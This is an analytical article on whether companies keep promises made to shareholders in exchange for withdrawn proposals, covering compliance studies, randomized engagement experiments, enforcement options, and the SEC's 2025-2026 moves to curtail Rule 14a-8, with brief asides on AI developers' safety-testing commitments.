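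Haan checked whether each company was still publishing everything it had promised about its political spending, and found that by January 2016 companies were not keeping ten of the 42 agreements. Four had apparently just stopped reporting, and three reported less than they had agreed to. The other three had been through a merger or acquisition, after which the company took down its old reports and published no new ones.

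The supermarket chain Safeway was one of the merger cases. In 2012 it promised New York State's pension fund annual reports, then in January 2015 it merged with Albertsons and left the stock market. That same month, the oil refiner Valero promised the fund that it would post a report on its public website every six months. It published one, covering the second half of 2014, and that was still the latest on the site in mid-February 2016. Anyone who knew about the promise could have noticed that later reports were missing.

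Whether a company appears to have kept an agreement can depend on when someone checks. Under a February 2014 deal with Philadelphia's pension board, the coal company Peabody had to publish a report every year. Peabody said in its corporate responsibility report for 2014 that the year's political contributions were listed on its website, but in October 2015 the newest list there was for 2013. Haan asked both Peabody and the pension board about it, and the missing report appeared by mid-January. Someone who checked only then would not have known it had been missing.

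Other companies kept their promises for years. The utility Dominion made its promise to Trillium in 2007, two years before the earliest of the 42 agreements. In 2016 it was still meeting the terms and in some respects exceeding them.

Haan tested whether the reports appeared and covered what the company had promised, but not whether they were accurate. Other research she cites gives some reason to doubt that they were. Ford told shareholders in 2010 and 2011 that its policy was not to contribute to political organisations, but it paid five of them between 2011 and 2013. A 2011 study found 57 large companies whose policies appeared to forbid political spending, but 34 of them had spent money on politics. These were general policies, not withdrawal agreements, but a false report under an agreement would be just as hard to spot from the company's website.

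### Why the results differ

Companies were keeping 32 of the 42 agreements in Haan's study, or 76 percent, slightly more than the 73 percent in Ceres's. Even so, Haan described a "high rate of settlement failure", while Ceres described "a substantial level of follow-through". Haan also used a stricter standard, counting a company as a failure if it disclosed a little less than it had promised.

The two studies differ mainly in how often companies did nothing. In Ceres's study, companies did nothing on two of 66 promises, or 3 percent. In Haan's, companies had stopped publishing altogether for seven of the 42 agreements, or 17 percent.

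Much of this probably comes from the kind of promise. A board that has moved to annual elections doesn't have to do it again, and it would have to act openly to go back. A company that has published an emissions target can leave it on the website. But someone has to compile a political spending report every year, and the promise can lapse when that person leaves or a new owner takes over. A promise to test every new AI model for dangerous abilities before release would also require repeated work.

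Longer follow-up also reveals more failures to keep recurring promises. Haan's oldest agreements were more than six years old when she checked, but her newest dated from 2015, so companies had had little time to break them. She would probably have found more than ten failures if she had checked every agreement after six years. Ceres allowed three years for its later study and much less for the earlier one.

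The effect of who judges compliance is harder to estimate, because none of these studies compares an investor's and an outsider's grades for the same deals. Haan's interviews suggest that some investors would have had little to report, since a few told her that they didn't monitor compliance and relied on the press and the Center for Political Accountability to notice problems. Investors who don't check will tend to assume that the company kept its promise.

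### When the proposal wins a vote instead

The evidence for judging whether companies complied is better for proposals that went to a vote and won. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, asked both filers and companies what had happened to 78 proposals that won majorities in 2022. Filers reported that companies were fully implementing 23 percent of the proposals and partly implementing 14 percent, while companies reported fully or partly implementing about half.

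These percentages make companies look worse than they should. One person filed 28 of the 78 proposals and told PRI that he didn't follow up because he thought that was the job of the firms that advise investors on voting. The filers of two others didn't reply. Filers of the remaining 48 said companies were at least partly implementing 29 of them, or 60 percent. PRI also did its survey in November and December 2022, when companies had had less than a year since the votes to act.

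PRI lists 28 cases in which both the filer and the company said whether the company was acting. They agreed in 13 cases, the company gave the more favourable answer in another 13, and the filer did so in only two. At Caterpillar, where 96.5 percent of votes had supported a report on climate targets, the company said it had fully complied, while the filer said the company had not acted at all. ExxonMobil and its filer disagreed just as completely about a report on how the company would fare if the world reached net-zero emissions by 2050, a question similar to the one from 2014.

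So filers do not always judge companies generously. A filer who has publicly won a vote loses nothing by calling the company's response inadequate, whereas one who withdrew a proposal has vouched for the deal. The same investor could easily be strict after a vote and lenient after a withdrawal, which is a reason to treat Ceres's 73 percent as a high estimate.

People who agree on what a company did can also disagree about how much it matters. In 2021, 80 percent of the votes at the oil refiner Phillips 66 supported a climate proposal from Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group. Later that year the company promised to cut its emissions intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy, by 15 percent by 2030. The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ welcomed the move in a statement, *Phillips 66 increases ambition of GHG emissions reduction targets*, which described the company as the first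 American refiner to set a target that covered the fuel its customers burn. Ceres used the company as an example of action, but Follow This was unimpressed because Phillips 66 still planned to sell more fossil fuel, which would raise its total emissions.

According to Ceres, companies fully implemented nine of the 18 climate-related proposals that won majorities in 2021, mostly implemented two, partly implemented six, and did not implement one. The share fully or mostly implemented, 61 percent, is well above the roughly 40 percent that Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben found for winning proposals just after 2002 in *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders*.

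The gap between this 61 percent and the 73 percent for negotiated promises is weak evidence that negotiation works better, though Trellis' *2024 proxy season brings some strong commitments for climate action* (2024) draws that conclusion from it. The 61 percent is based on only 18 votes. If two more companies had mostly done what shareholders asked, the rate would have been 72 percent.

Proposals that reach a vote also tend to be those the two sides couldn't agree on. Kirsten Spalding of Ceres told Trellis that a vote means "there was some challenge in the dialogue". The seven winning proposals that companies did not fully or mostly implement support this, since five of them asked for efforts to cut scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and from customers using its products. For an oil company, cutting these emissions largely means selling less oil. The food companies Sysco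 and Bloomin' Brands also fell short, and Berridge and Gerson describe the emissions from their farm ingredients as a difficult puzzle.

The two rates use different standards. Ceres compared what companies did with the investor's original request if they had lost a vote, but with the agreed terms if they had made a deal, and those terms may have required much less. Suppose an investor asks two companies to cut their emissions, and both respond by publishing a report about emissions. A company that had negotiated the request down to a report has fully kept its promise, while one that had lost a vote on the original request has at best partly implemented it.

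## Would the companies have acted anyway?

A company can keep its promise without the agreement having changed anything. Suppose a retailer has already decided to publish its greenhouse gas emissions in June when an investor files a proposal asking for those figures. The retailer agrees, the investor withdraws the proposal, and the report appears on time. The investor announces a success, and anyone checking compliance records a kept promise, but the public gets nothing it wouldn't have got anyway.

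An agreement may also achieve a lot even if the company breaks its promise. For example, a company that had no plans to reduce its plastic packaging might promise to halve it, then cut it by only a quarter. So the share of promises that companies keep, about three-quarters in the main studies, doesn't show how much the agreements changed. That depends on what the same companies would have done without an agreement, which nobody can observe, so researchers have to estimate it from similar companies.

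Finding a fair comparison is hard because investors choose whom to ask and what to ask for. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, point out that asset managers look more successful if they request things a company is already moving towards, and that their access to management helps them identify those things. A high success rate may therefore reflect investors' knowledge of a company's plans rather than their influence on those plans.

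### Which proposals companies settle

*Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* (Bauer, Moers and Viehs, 2015) covers more than 12,000 proposals that investors filed at large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies from 1997 to 2009. The investors withdrew about a fifth of them. *Active Ownership* (Viehs, 2013), a doctoral dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, lists withdrawal rates by topic.

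| Topic of the proposal | Filed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 162 | 51% |
| Endorsing the Ceres principles, an environmental code | 128 | 49% |
| Discrimination | 538 | 45% |
| Climate change | 333 | 36% |
| Executive pay | 2,637 | 18% |
| Human rights | 103 | 17% |
| Takeovers and sales of the company | 332 | 8% |
| Nuclear power | 52 | 0% |

Viehs thinks managers agree to social and environmental requests more readily because the changes are easier to make and cost less. The table mostly fits this explanation. A company can add a line to its anti-discrimination policy far more quickly and cheaply than a utility can change how it runs a nuclear plant. Chief executives who owned more of their company's stock were less likely to settle proposals about governance, where their own power was at stake, but their holdings made no measurable difference to whether they settled social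 and environmental proposals.

The same pattern appears among climate proposals alone. *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change* (Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) examines 944 climate proposals that investors filed at 343 American companies between 2009 and 2022. Investors withdrew 56 percent of the requests for disclosure, such as publishing emissions figures, but only 38 percent of the requests about operations, such as cutting emissions. Proposals at companies in carbon-intensive industries were also more likely to go to a vote.

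Investor pressure probably matters as well as cost. *An analysis of withdrawn shareholder proposals* (Foley, Cebula and colleagues, 2015) found that unions often refiled a proposal that had won substantial support the year before, and then withdrew it. They did so more often when the earlier vote was higher and when the company had performed poorly. Such a company probably settled because it was under pressure, so the agreement is more likely to have changed what it did. Viehs also found that the kinds of pay proposal most likely to be withdrawn tended to win more votes when they reached the ballot, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

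These studies record that a proponent withdrew a proposal, but not what the company gave in return. Bauer and colleagues treat withdrawal as a sign of a successful negotiation, but accept that some companies offer only symbolic changes, or "lip service". Their data can't distinguish those deals from real concessions or unilateral withdrawals.

### Did withdrawn proposals change executive pay?

Pay is a useful test because researchers can measure the result in dollars. Viehs estimated how likely each pay proposal was to be withdrawn, given the company's finances and ownership and the type of investor that filed it. He then paired 299 withdrawn proposals with 299 that had gone to a vote but had looked about equally likely to be withdrawn, and compared how the chief executives' pay changed over the following year.

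Total pay fell by an average of $0.7 million after a withdrawal and rose by $0.5 million after a vote, across the 204 pairs with figures for it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Viehs then split the pairs according to how much support the voted proposal had won.

Where support had been below the median, pay fell by $1.7 million after withdrawals and rose by $2.8 million after votes, a statistically significant difference. Bauer and colleagues base their claim that withdrawn proposals change pay on this comparison with unpopular proposals. Where support had been above the median, pay instead rose by $0.6 million after withdrawals and fell by $2.5 million after votes. Viehs tested only whether withdrawals had done better than votes, but his figures imply that bonuses in this half of the sample fell significantly more after a vote.

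Withdrawal therefore looks more effective than a weak vote and less effective than a strong one, but the data may not support even that conclusion. Viehs split the pairs by how shareholders had voted at the company that held the vote, which should have little to do with pay at the company where the proposal was withdrawn. Yet average pay at the companies with withdrawn proposals fell by $1.7 million in one half of the pairs and rose by $0.6 million in the other. A difference that large suggests that much of the result is noise.

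More fundamentally, the pairing can't show what would have happened without a proposal, because all the companies had received one. It also can't identify the boards that had already decided to cut pay before the investor wrote to them.

### Better ratings, similar emissions

Diaz-Rainey and colleagues compared companies that had received a climate proposal with companies that hadn't. They matched each targeted company with one of similar revenue in the same industry group and year, then tracked both companies' emissions and Bloomberg environmental ratings from the year before the proposal to two years after it.

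Ratings rose by 50 percent at the targeted companies and by 31 percent at the matched ones. The gap of almost 20 percentage points is the study's headline result, but the matched companies managed about three-fifths of the improvement without any climate proposal. Emissions fell by 8 percent at the targeted companies and 7 percent at the others, which is no measurable difference. (The emissions figures leave out scope 3, which for an oil company is most of the total.)

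Bloomberg bases its ratings on public information, so a company may be able to raise its rating partly by publishing more. Diaz-Rainey and colleagues say it is an open question whether the higher ratings reflect real change or "virtue signaling".

The matching was also imperfect. Of the targeted companies, 57 percent were in carbon-intensive industries, compared with 31 percent of the matched ones. Among carbon-intensive companies alone, the gap in ratings shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Emissions in these industries fell by 13 percent at targeted companies and 6 percent at matched ones. That difference would be important if real, but it could be due to chance because there were fewer than 50 observations on each side.

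These figures cover every targeted company, whatever happened to the proposal, so they don't measure the effect of withdrawal agreements. Among targeted companies only, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues found that ratings improved slightly less after withdrawals than after votes. They estimate the difference at roughly a tenth of a point for a company with an average rating of about 3. Emissions changed by about the same amount in both cases.

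### Three hundred letters

The best evidence that private requests can change what companies do comes from Heeb and Kölbel, who randomly chose which companies received a request. They worked with a firm that runs stock indices, the lists of shares that many funds copy. The firm was due to phase out companies from its climate indices if they lacked a science-based target, an emissions target that the non-profit Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) has checked against the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

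The index provider could write to only 300 of the 1,227 companies in the study, none of which appeared to have committed to such a target. Heeb and Kölbel chose the 300 at random within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each company's board, explained the rules and asked the company to commit to a target by the end of the year. The rules were public and applied to all 1,227 companies, so the experiment measured the effect of the letter rather than the rules. Heeb and Kölbel registered their plan in advance and took the results from SBTi's public register.

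A year later, 63 of the 300 companies that got the letter (21.0 percent) had set a target or committed to one. Of the 927 that got no letter, 146 (15.7 percent) had done so. At that rate, about 47 of the 300 would have acted anyway, which leaves about 16 that acted because of the letter. Given Heeb and Kölbel's margin of error, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 30. Without a comparison group, an investor who sent the same letters could have claimed all 63 as successes.

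That doesn't mean three-quarters of withdrawal agreements are worthless. The index provider didn't file a proposal or negotiate, and a company may take the prospect of a vote more seriously than a letter. But the provider wrote to companies at random, whereas an investor who picks companies that are about to act would win more commitments that those companies would have made anyway. Heeb and Kölbel warn against stretching the result, because the request cost little to meet at first, came from a chief executive and was backed by a credible threat of exclusion. They don't know whether a request for an expensive reform would work as well.

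The letter's early effect was also limited to promises. A company that commits has 24 months to produce a target for SBTi to check. After one year, 4.0 percent of the companies that got the letter had a verified target, compared with 4.5 percent of those that didn't.

The longer-term results are more encouraging. In *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper they have since updated, Kölbel and Heeb (2024) report that the letter raised the share of companies that committed to or set a target by 6.4 percentage points within two years. They also estimate that it cut companies' reported emissions by about 18 percent after four years. This is the strongest evidence so far that a private request can change what companies do as well as what they promise.

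However, the 18 percent cut is surprisingly large. If it is the average across all the companies that got the letter, the additional targets alone can't explain it. Even if the extra 6.4 percent of companies had stopped emitting, the average cut would have been only 6.4 percent. The letter would also have had to influence companies that would have set a target anyway or that never set one. That is possible, since a letter to the chair could start a discussion that doesn't end in a formal target, but it needs an explanation.

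### When investors act together

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2025), in *Coordinated Engagements*, studied dialogue closer to what investors usually do. Between 2007 and 2015, the PRI investor network started 31 projects in which groups of investors approached companies, mostly in private, about environmental and social issues. In many projects, PRI and the investors scored each company before and after the talks and counted a rise in the score as a success. Of 1,077 engagements with a recorded result, 52.7 percent succeeded.

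That rate has the same weakness as a compliance rate, because a company's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the investors. In a project on corporate climate lobbying, every engagement succeeded. Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming to 2 degrees, which suggests that the companies would have acted anyway. PRI's targets also already had better environmental and social ratings than their peers, and the better-rated targets were more likely to do what the investors asked.

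Dimson and colleagues mainly compare engagements that had a lead investor, who took charge of the dialogue, with engagements that had none. Those with a leader succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for those without. PRI decided which projects would have leaders, so investors couldn't simply volunteer to lead the easy ones. After matching the companies on characteristics such as size, growth, share returns and home country, Dimson and colleagues still found that having a leader raised the chance of success by 23 to 31 percentage points.

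The link between having a leader and success is indirect evidence that dialogue works, because leadership shouldn't have mattered if companies had ignored the investors and followed their own plans. But none of the projects that PRI started before 2010 had leaders, and almost all of those it started from mid-2012 did. Companies may have become more willing to act on these issues in the meantime, and Dimson and colleagues couldn't control for the year because it overlapped so closely with whether a project had a leader. The scores also combined policies, disclosure and implementation, so the success rate doesn't show how often companies changed their conduct.

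### How to isolate the effect of an agreement

A convincing study would start with more suitable companies than the investors could approach and randomly assign them to three groups. Investors would leave the first group alone. They would file the same proposal at every company in the other two, but would be willing to settle with the second group and insist on a vote in the third. Comparing the first two groups would show the combined effect of filing and negotiating, and comparing the last two would show whether being willing to settle helped. The researchers would have to count every company in each group, including those that refused a deal, because looking only at companies that agreed would again select the ones that found the request easy.

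Before any talks, the investors would give an independent party the exact request and a record of whatever the company had already announced on the subject. This would prevent anyone from measuring success against a later, weaker request or crediting the agreement for a plan the company had already announced. People outside the negotiation would judge the results without knowing which group a company was in. They would also need to choose their measures carefully, since an oil company's emissions per dollar of revenue, for example, fall whenever the oil price rises.

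The main obstacle is the small number of companies. A study would need more than 800 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one-year result of Heeb and Kölbel's letters. ICCR's members filed only 436 proposals on all subjects in 2026. If agreements had a much larger effect, such as raising the share of companies that acted from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 companies per group would be enough.

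Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so nobody could run this experiment on them. A researcher would need dated documents instead. If a developer promised an investor to test its models for a particular danger, its internal plans from before the investor's request would show whether it already intended to run the test.

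## What happens when a company breaks its promise?

Very little usually happens. No regulator enforces withdrawal agreements, and the investor who made the deal is often the only outsider who knows what the company agreed to. That investor can file the proposal again, vote against directors, complain publicly or go to court. Most investors who have acted have filed again or threatened to, but the SEC has weakened that threat since early 2025 and now wants to abolish the rule that lets investors file proposals.

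### Bank of America, AT&T and Bunge

In 2021 Bank of America promised to stop financing fossil fuel projects in the Arctic, and the investor who had filed a proposal withdrew it. The bank published its restrictions but later took them down. By 2024 it applied "enhanced due diligence" to such projects instead, according to Berridge and Gerson. This only means that the bank looks harder at a project before deciding, so it could still finance every one.

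Bank of America's broken promise on the Arctic didn't stop investors from accepting a new one on deforestation in 2026. That may be sensible, since an investor who cares about forests gains little by refusing a deal because of the Arctic. But an investor who knows the history could ask for a fixed term and public notice of any change, which would make it harder for the bank to drop the new promise quietly.

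AT&T's case ended in court. After receiving a shareholder proposal in 2020, the telecoms company began publishing its EEO-1 report, which breaks down its workforce by race, ethnicity and gender. It did so from 2021 through 2023 and stopped in 2024. In December 2025 four New York City pension funds, which together held about $209 million of AT&T stock, asked the board to adopt a policy of publishing the report.

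AT&T told the SEC that it would leave the proposal off the ballot because it concerned ordinary business, and SEC staff did not object. The funds sued in federal court in mid-February 2026. About a week later, AT&T agreed to hold the vote, as CIO's *AT&T Agrees to Allow Shareholder Proposal Submitted by NYC Pension Funds* (2026) reported. AT&T paid no penalty, and each side covered its own legal costs.

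It is unclear whether AT&T broke an agreement. CIO says the company published the reports "in response to" the 2020 proposal, but doesn't say whether the proponent withdrew that proposal or whether AT&T promised anything in return. If AT&T promised only three years of reports, it kept that promise in full. Manifest's *Shareholders' Success* (2026) doesn't mention a deal either. It also says that AT&T failed to submit the 2024 report to the federal agency that collects it, whereas CIO says the company submits the report every year and only stopped making it public. CIO's version better fits the funds' proposal, which asked AT&T to publish the report.

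The lawsuit concerned the excluded proposal, not the missing reports, so it got the funds a vote on the proposal but not the data. A vote on this subject is of little use at the moment. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, by Zepralka, Perry and colleagues at the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), counted 13 votes on workforce diversity that season. None passed, and median support was below 2 percent. Some came from opponents of diversity programmes, whose proposals usually do badly, so the median may understate support for a request like the funds'.

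Bunge, which trades soybeans and other crops, disappointed investors without breaking its promise. In 2021 a majority of shareholders backed a proposal asking it to stop wild land from being turned into farmland, and Bunge then promised to eliminate the clearing of native vegetation from its supply chain by 2025. The wording let Bunge keep buying crops from recently cleared land until December 31, 2025, which gave farmers a reason to clear land quickly. Bunge made this promise after a vote, not in exchange for a withdrawal, but a negotiated promise could easily have the same gap.

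In early 2024 six investors filed a second proposal and withdrew it after Bunge made the cutoff a year earlier. According to PRI, the company also agreed to monitor all its soy with geospatial data, report on deforestation risks and disclose more about its indirect suppliers. The investors were able to fix the problem because the first policy was public and they could file again. Even so, the new cutoff left farmers most of 2024 to clear land.

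### Filing again

Several investors told Haan that they had enforced social or environmental agreements by refiling the proposal or threatening to. Refiling takes few resources, and the company already knows the investor is willing to file. But shareholders normally vote on proposals only once a year, so a broken promise can go unanswered for a long time.

Suppose a company holds its annual meeting every May and must receive proposals by early December. In February 2027 it promises to publish a report by the end of the year, and the investor withdraws its proposal. If the report hasn't appeared by January 2028, the investor will have missed the deadline for that year's meeting and can't get a vote until May 2029. An AI developer that had promised to test its models before release could release several without testing them in that time. The investor could shorten the delay by insisting on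 an autumn due date.

To file again, the investor must also still own the stock, and the smallest shareholders must have held it for three years. A fund that sold its shares after making a deal would have to buy them back and restart the holding period. Other shareholders may qualify, but they often don't know that the company made a promise. A company that has kept part of its promise can also argue that it has already substantially done what the new proposal calls for.

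Investors who dislike a promise can file proposals too. In 2022 a majority of Home Depot's shareholders supported an audit of the company's effects on racial equity, and the company agreed to carry it out. The next year it received a proposal to cancel the audit. The board opposed it and very few shareholders supported it, but PRI says the proposal delayed the audit, which Home Depot completed in February 2024.

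Sometimes a company can stop an investor from filing at all. In 2014, Arjuna Capital and another group withdrew a climate proposal at ExxonMobil in return for a report that avoided their main question. Ten years later, Exxon sued Arjuna and Follow This to keep another climate proposal off its ballot. The court dismissed the case only after the investors had promised not to file any more climate proposals at the company, a much more definite promise than Exxon had given Arjuna in 2014.

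### Voting against directors and going public

Shareholders can also vote against the directors they hold responsible. In autumn 2025 Microsoft excluded a proposal from the investor John Chevedden for an independent board chair, saying it had arrived late. In response, he urged shareholders to vote against Sandra Peterson, chair of the board's governance committee (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*). Directors care about their own elections, and shareholders could still use this remedy if Rule 14a-8 were abolished.

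Removing a director takes a lot of votes, however, and most shareholders won't try it over one missing report. At a company whose founders control the vote, other shareholders can't remove a director at all.

The largest investors have also become more cautious. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company can usually file a short ownership form if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. In February 2025, SEC staff changed their guidance, which, according to Zepralka and colleagues, made it less clear whether an investor that engages with management can still use that form. Many large funds responded by changing how they talk to companies. The funds whose votes could most easily unseat a director therefore have a reason not to threaten to do so.

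Publicity costs less than a lawsuit and can work faster than a vote. Peabody's missing political spending report appeared after Haan asked about it, though her only power over the company was the ability to write about it. Investors can also appeal to other shareholders in letters, which they must file publicly with the SEC if they own more than $5 million of the stock.

In one such letter, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Investor Advocates for Social Justice asks shareholders to support a proposal at Microsoft's meeting on December 8, 2026. The proposal asks the company to assess whether its human rights checks are effective and whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. An order of nuns filed the proposal with 55 other shareholders. Nuns were also among the investors who withdrew a proposal in 2021 when Microsoft promised a human rights review.

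The letter doesn't accuse Microsoft of breaking that promise, and the company publicly confirmed the review. But the new proposal shows some investors still doubt whether Microsoft's checks work. A similar request won more than 26 percent of the vote in 2025, a strong result for this kind of proposal and one the investors can publicise.

Publicity only works if someone notices the breach, which is more likely when outsiders feel the effects. In October 2025 Microsoft signed an agreement with Boyer Research not to discriminate against religious or conservative non-profits that wanted its charity discount. Boyer Research dropped a planned shareholder proposal in return, according to Catholic News Agency (2025). A charity that Microsoft turned away would have good reason to complain. But if a company skipped a promised safety test, the people at risk probably wouldn't know.

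### Going to court

An investor could in principle sue for breach of contract. Haan thinks withdrawal agreements should be enforceable, because each side gives up something of value. But most of the agreements she read had no end date, and courts are reluctant to enforce a promise that lasts forever. A court could assume a reasonable period instead. Haan suggests a year, since the investor gave up one year's chance at a vote, or longer if the agreement also made it harder to file again.

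If a court set the term at one year, the agreement would not help much against a company that stopped reporting later. Valero, which promised a report every six months and stopped after one, would have owed only one or two more. Investors could avoid this by writing a fixed term into the agreement. Some deals aren't meant to be enforceable, such as the repair agreement that As You Sow and Microsoft signed in 2021, which the campaign's leader said was not legally binding.

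Damages would also be hard to predict, because the investor has given up an advisory vote that it would probably have lost, and the value of that vote is hard to estimate. The investor would do better to ask the court to order the company to keep its promise. A judge could order a company to publish a list of donations and see whether it did, but deciding whether an AI developer had tested a model properly would require expert evidence and access to the company's systems.

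When Haan wrote in 2016, no institutional investor had sued to enforce a withdrawal agreement. In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, the Jones Day lawyers Keel, May and colleagues (2026) count six proponents who sued in the 2026 season, all over excluded proposals rather than broken withdrawal agreements. One dispute, between the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Axon, ended with Axon agreeing to disclose political spending over five years. If Axon stops early, the foundation can at least point to the stated period.

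An investor who suspects a breach but lacks proof may be able to demand the company's records. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders inspect certain records if they have a proper purpose. In 2013 New York State's pension fund sued the chip maker Qualcomm for failing to comply with such a request, and Qualcomm soon agreed to disclose its political spending. The case did not involve a broken promise, but demanding records could suit AI safety promises, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The public might still learn nothing, because these lawsuits also tend to end in private settlements, according to Haan.

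A company takes a greater legal risk by lying about keeping a promise than by openly dropping it. In 2012 the health insurer Aetna accidentally revealed, in a filing to insurance regulators, that it had given $3.3 million to a politically active non-profit the year before. It had left such payments out of its voluntary report on political spending. Aetna's chief executive said the company didn't have to disclose the $3.3 million because the money had paid for educational activities. A shareholder sued for securities fraud in 2013, citing serious discrepancies between Aetna's reports and the records of non-profits that reported receiving its money.

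A securities fraud claim requires a false or misleading statement about something material, and most withdrawal agreements are too minor to affect the share price. A promise that a company made sincerely and later abandoned is usually not a false statement. Some investors have asked companies to acknowledge their new policies in the proxy statement, where an untrue statement carries more legal risk. Haan says it isn't settled whether a vague acknowledgement would count as material when shareholders aren't voting on the subject.

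### Why investors rarely enforce a promise

Haan's main explanation is financial. An investor gets the credit as soon as it announces a deal, but it alone would then pay to monitor the company and pursue it for breaking its promise. Some investors didn't monitor compliance, which Haan takes as a sign that compliance may not have been the goal of the deal.

She also considers a kinder explanation, that investors trust managers to keep their word and managers mostly do. Companies were still keeping most of the agreements she studied, so this trust was often justified, but it doesn't explain why investors did so little about the broken ones. An investor may also prefer not to fight a company it wants to persuade on another subject next year. That would be a good reason for silence, but it would leave the promise unenforced.

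Haan proposes several changes that would make enforcement easier:

- The SEC could let an investor file again after a broken promise even if it had sold its shares and bought them back, or let any eligible shareholder revive the withdrawn proposal.
- State courts or legislatures could rule that directors and officers breach their duty of loyalty when they stop honouring an agreement, because they have cheated the proponent and deprived other shareholders of a vote.
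- If companies had to announce agreements on a Form 8-K, they might also have to announce when they ended one.

The last change would probably be the most useful to outsiders, since they would learn of a broken promise without anyone having to search for it. The SEC has since moved in the opposite direction.

### How companies gained more freedom to exclude proposals

In February 2025, with that year's proxy season well under way, SEC staff withdrew earlier guidance that had favoured investors and set out when, in their view, a company could exclude a proposal because it had little economic relevance or concerned ordinary business. A company might well argue that its product testing is ordinary business. However, about 90 percent of AI proposals filed since 2024 went to a vote, according to Zepralka and colleagues, so companies have rarely kept them off the ballot so far.

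The bigger change came on November 17, 2025, when the staff announced they would stop ruling on almost all requests to exclude proposals. They blamed a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown and said companies already had plenty of guidance. They made an exception for requests arguing that a proposal was improper under state law, though no company had used that exception when Zepralka and colleagues wrote.

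A company could still get a letter from the staff if it stated, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. The staff would reply that they did not object, without checking whether the company's reasons were sound. Of roughly 191 notices that companies sent for the 2026 season, 158 received such a letter. Companies withdrew 18 others and asked for no response to the remaining 15.

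Under this system, the American Family Association would have had to sue to get the kind of ruling that SEC staff issued on Deere's arguments in January 2025.

On August 14, 2026, SEC staff stopped sending even the letters of no objection. Keel and colleagues think this changes little in practice, because the letters involved no legal review. A company that excludes a proposal must still send its reasons to the SEC and the proponent.

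Surprisingly, companies did not exclude a larger share of proposals in 2026. They kept 97 of the proposals from ICCR members off the ballot, or 22 percent, compared with 24 percent in 2025 and only 2 percent in 2023. Zepralka and colleagues also found no material increase across the market. But ICCR members filed far more governance proposals in 2026, so the exclusion rate for their social and environmental proposals could have risen even though the overall rate did not.

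Fear of lawsuits may have held companies back. Zepralka and colleagues say that it influenced many companies' responses to proposals, and Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) advises companies to plan early and engage with shareholders because some proponents are willing to sue. Large pension funds may therefore have as much bargaining power as before, as AT&T's quick decision to give in suggests. A small religious order can file a proposal for almost nothing, but suing is expensive. If a company breaks a promise to such an investor, it can exclude the investor's next proposal with little risk of a lawsuit.

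### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published on September 16, would end the federal requirement that companies put qualifying proposals on their ballots. State law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders could still file them.

The SEC's main argument is now that the rule exceeds its powers under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, on which the rule is based. It also argues that many of the original reasons for the rule have proved wrong or become less important, and that the rule forces the agency to interpret state law. In its view, a federal rule has also kept states and companies from developing their own arrangements.

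The SEC also objects that the rule has become a way to influence dealings between companies and shareholders, a use its creators did not intend. Private bargaining over withdrawals seems to be a good example. That influence is much of the rule's value to investors, because few social or environmental proposals would win a vote.

The rule dates from 1942, and As You Sow (2026) says that repeal would end 83 years of federal protection for shareholders' right to raise concerns. It is odd that the SEC has only now concluded that it lacked the power to make the rule, though the rule's age doesn't prove that Congress authorised it. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say that a lawsuit could put the repeal on hold. Judges would not have to accept the SEC's reading of the statute, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies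 on unclear laws.

The two sides also disagree about costs. The SEC expects repeal to save companies about $39.6 million a year, but it puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie, who opposes repeal, cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe linking the passage of a governance proposal to a share price 1.3 percent higher than otherwise expected. At a company worth $10 billion, that would be $130 million, more than three times what the SEC expects all companies together to save in a year. But this research covers governance proposals that won a vote, so it isn't evidence that deals on climate or AI make companies more valuable.

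Some investors worry about leaving the matter to the states because companies can choose where to incorporate. Webb and Gambetta report warnings of a "race to bottom", in which states would compete for companies by giving shareholders fewer rights. McRitchie points out that boards can also often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. A petition quoted by ESG Dive asked the SEC to consider a middle course that would keep the federal rule but end staff review of exclusions. The staff have already stopped reviewing them, so this would largely preserve the current arrangement.

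A second part of the plan would weaken the main alternative to the rule. An investor can sometimes raise a proposal at the meeting under the company's bylaws and pay for its own campaign, as Trillium threatened to do at BJ's Wholesale. Most shareholders vote in advance by giving the company a proxy, which authorises it to vote on their behalf. At present the company often can't use those proxies to vote on a proposal it left out of its materials.

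Under the new rule, a company could seek authority to vote those proxies as it wished unless the shareholder ticked a box to refuse. Many shareholders would probably leave the box empty, and the company could then use their votes to defeat the proposal. The SEC also considered requiring shareholders to tick a box to grant this authority. If it adopts the first version, which it prefers, a threat like Trillium's would be much weaker.

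As of December 1, 2026, the SEC had not taken a final vote. The public comment period closed on November 20, and McRitchie thought a decision could come before the 2027 season. He wants Congress to press the SEC to withdraw the plan, or at least to let the current rule govern proposals investors have already filed.

Repealing the rule could also weaken promises companies have already made. Toll Brothers, for example, agreed in 2026 to report certain emissions for three years. If it stopped after one year and the rule had been repealed, the investor might have no way to get a new proposal onto the ballot.

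### Microsoft's promise to keep accepting proposals

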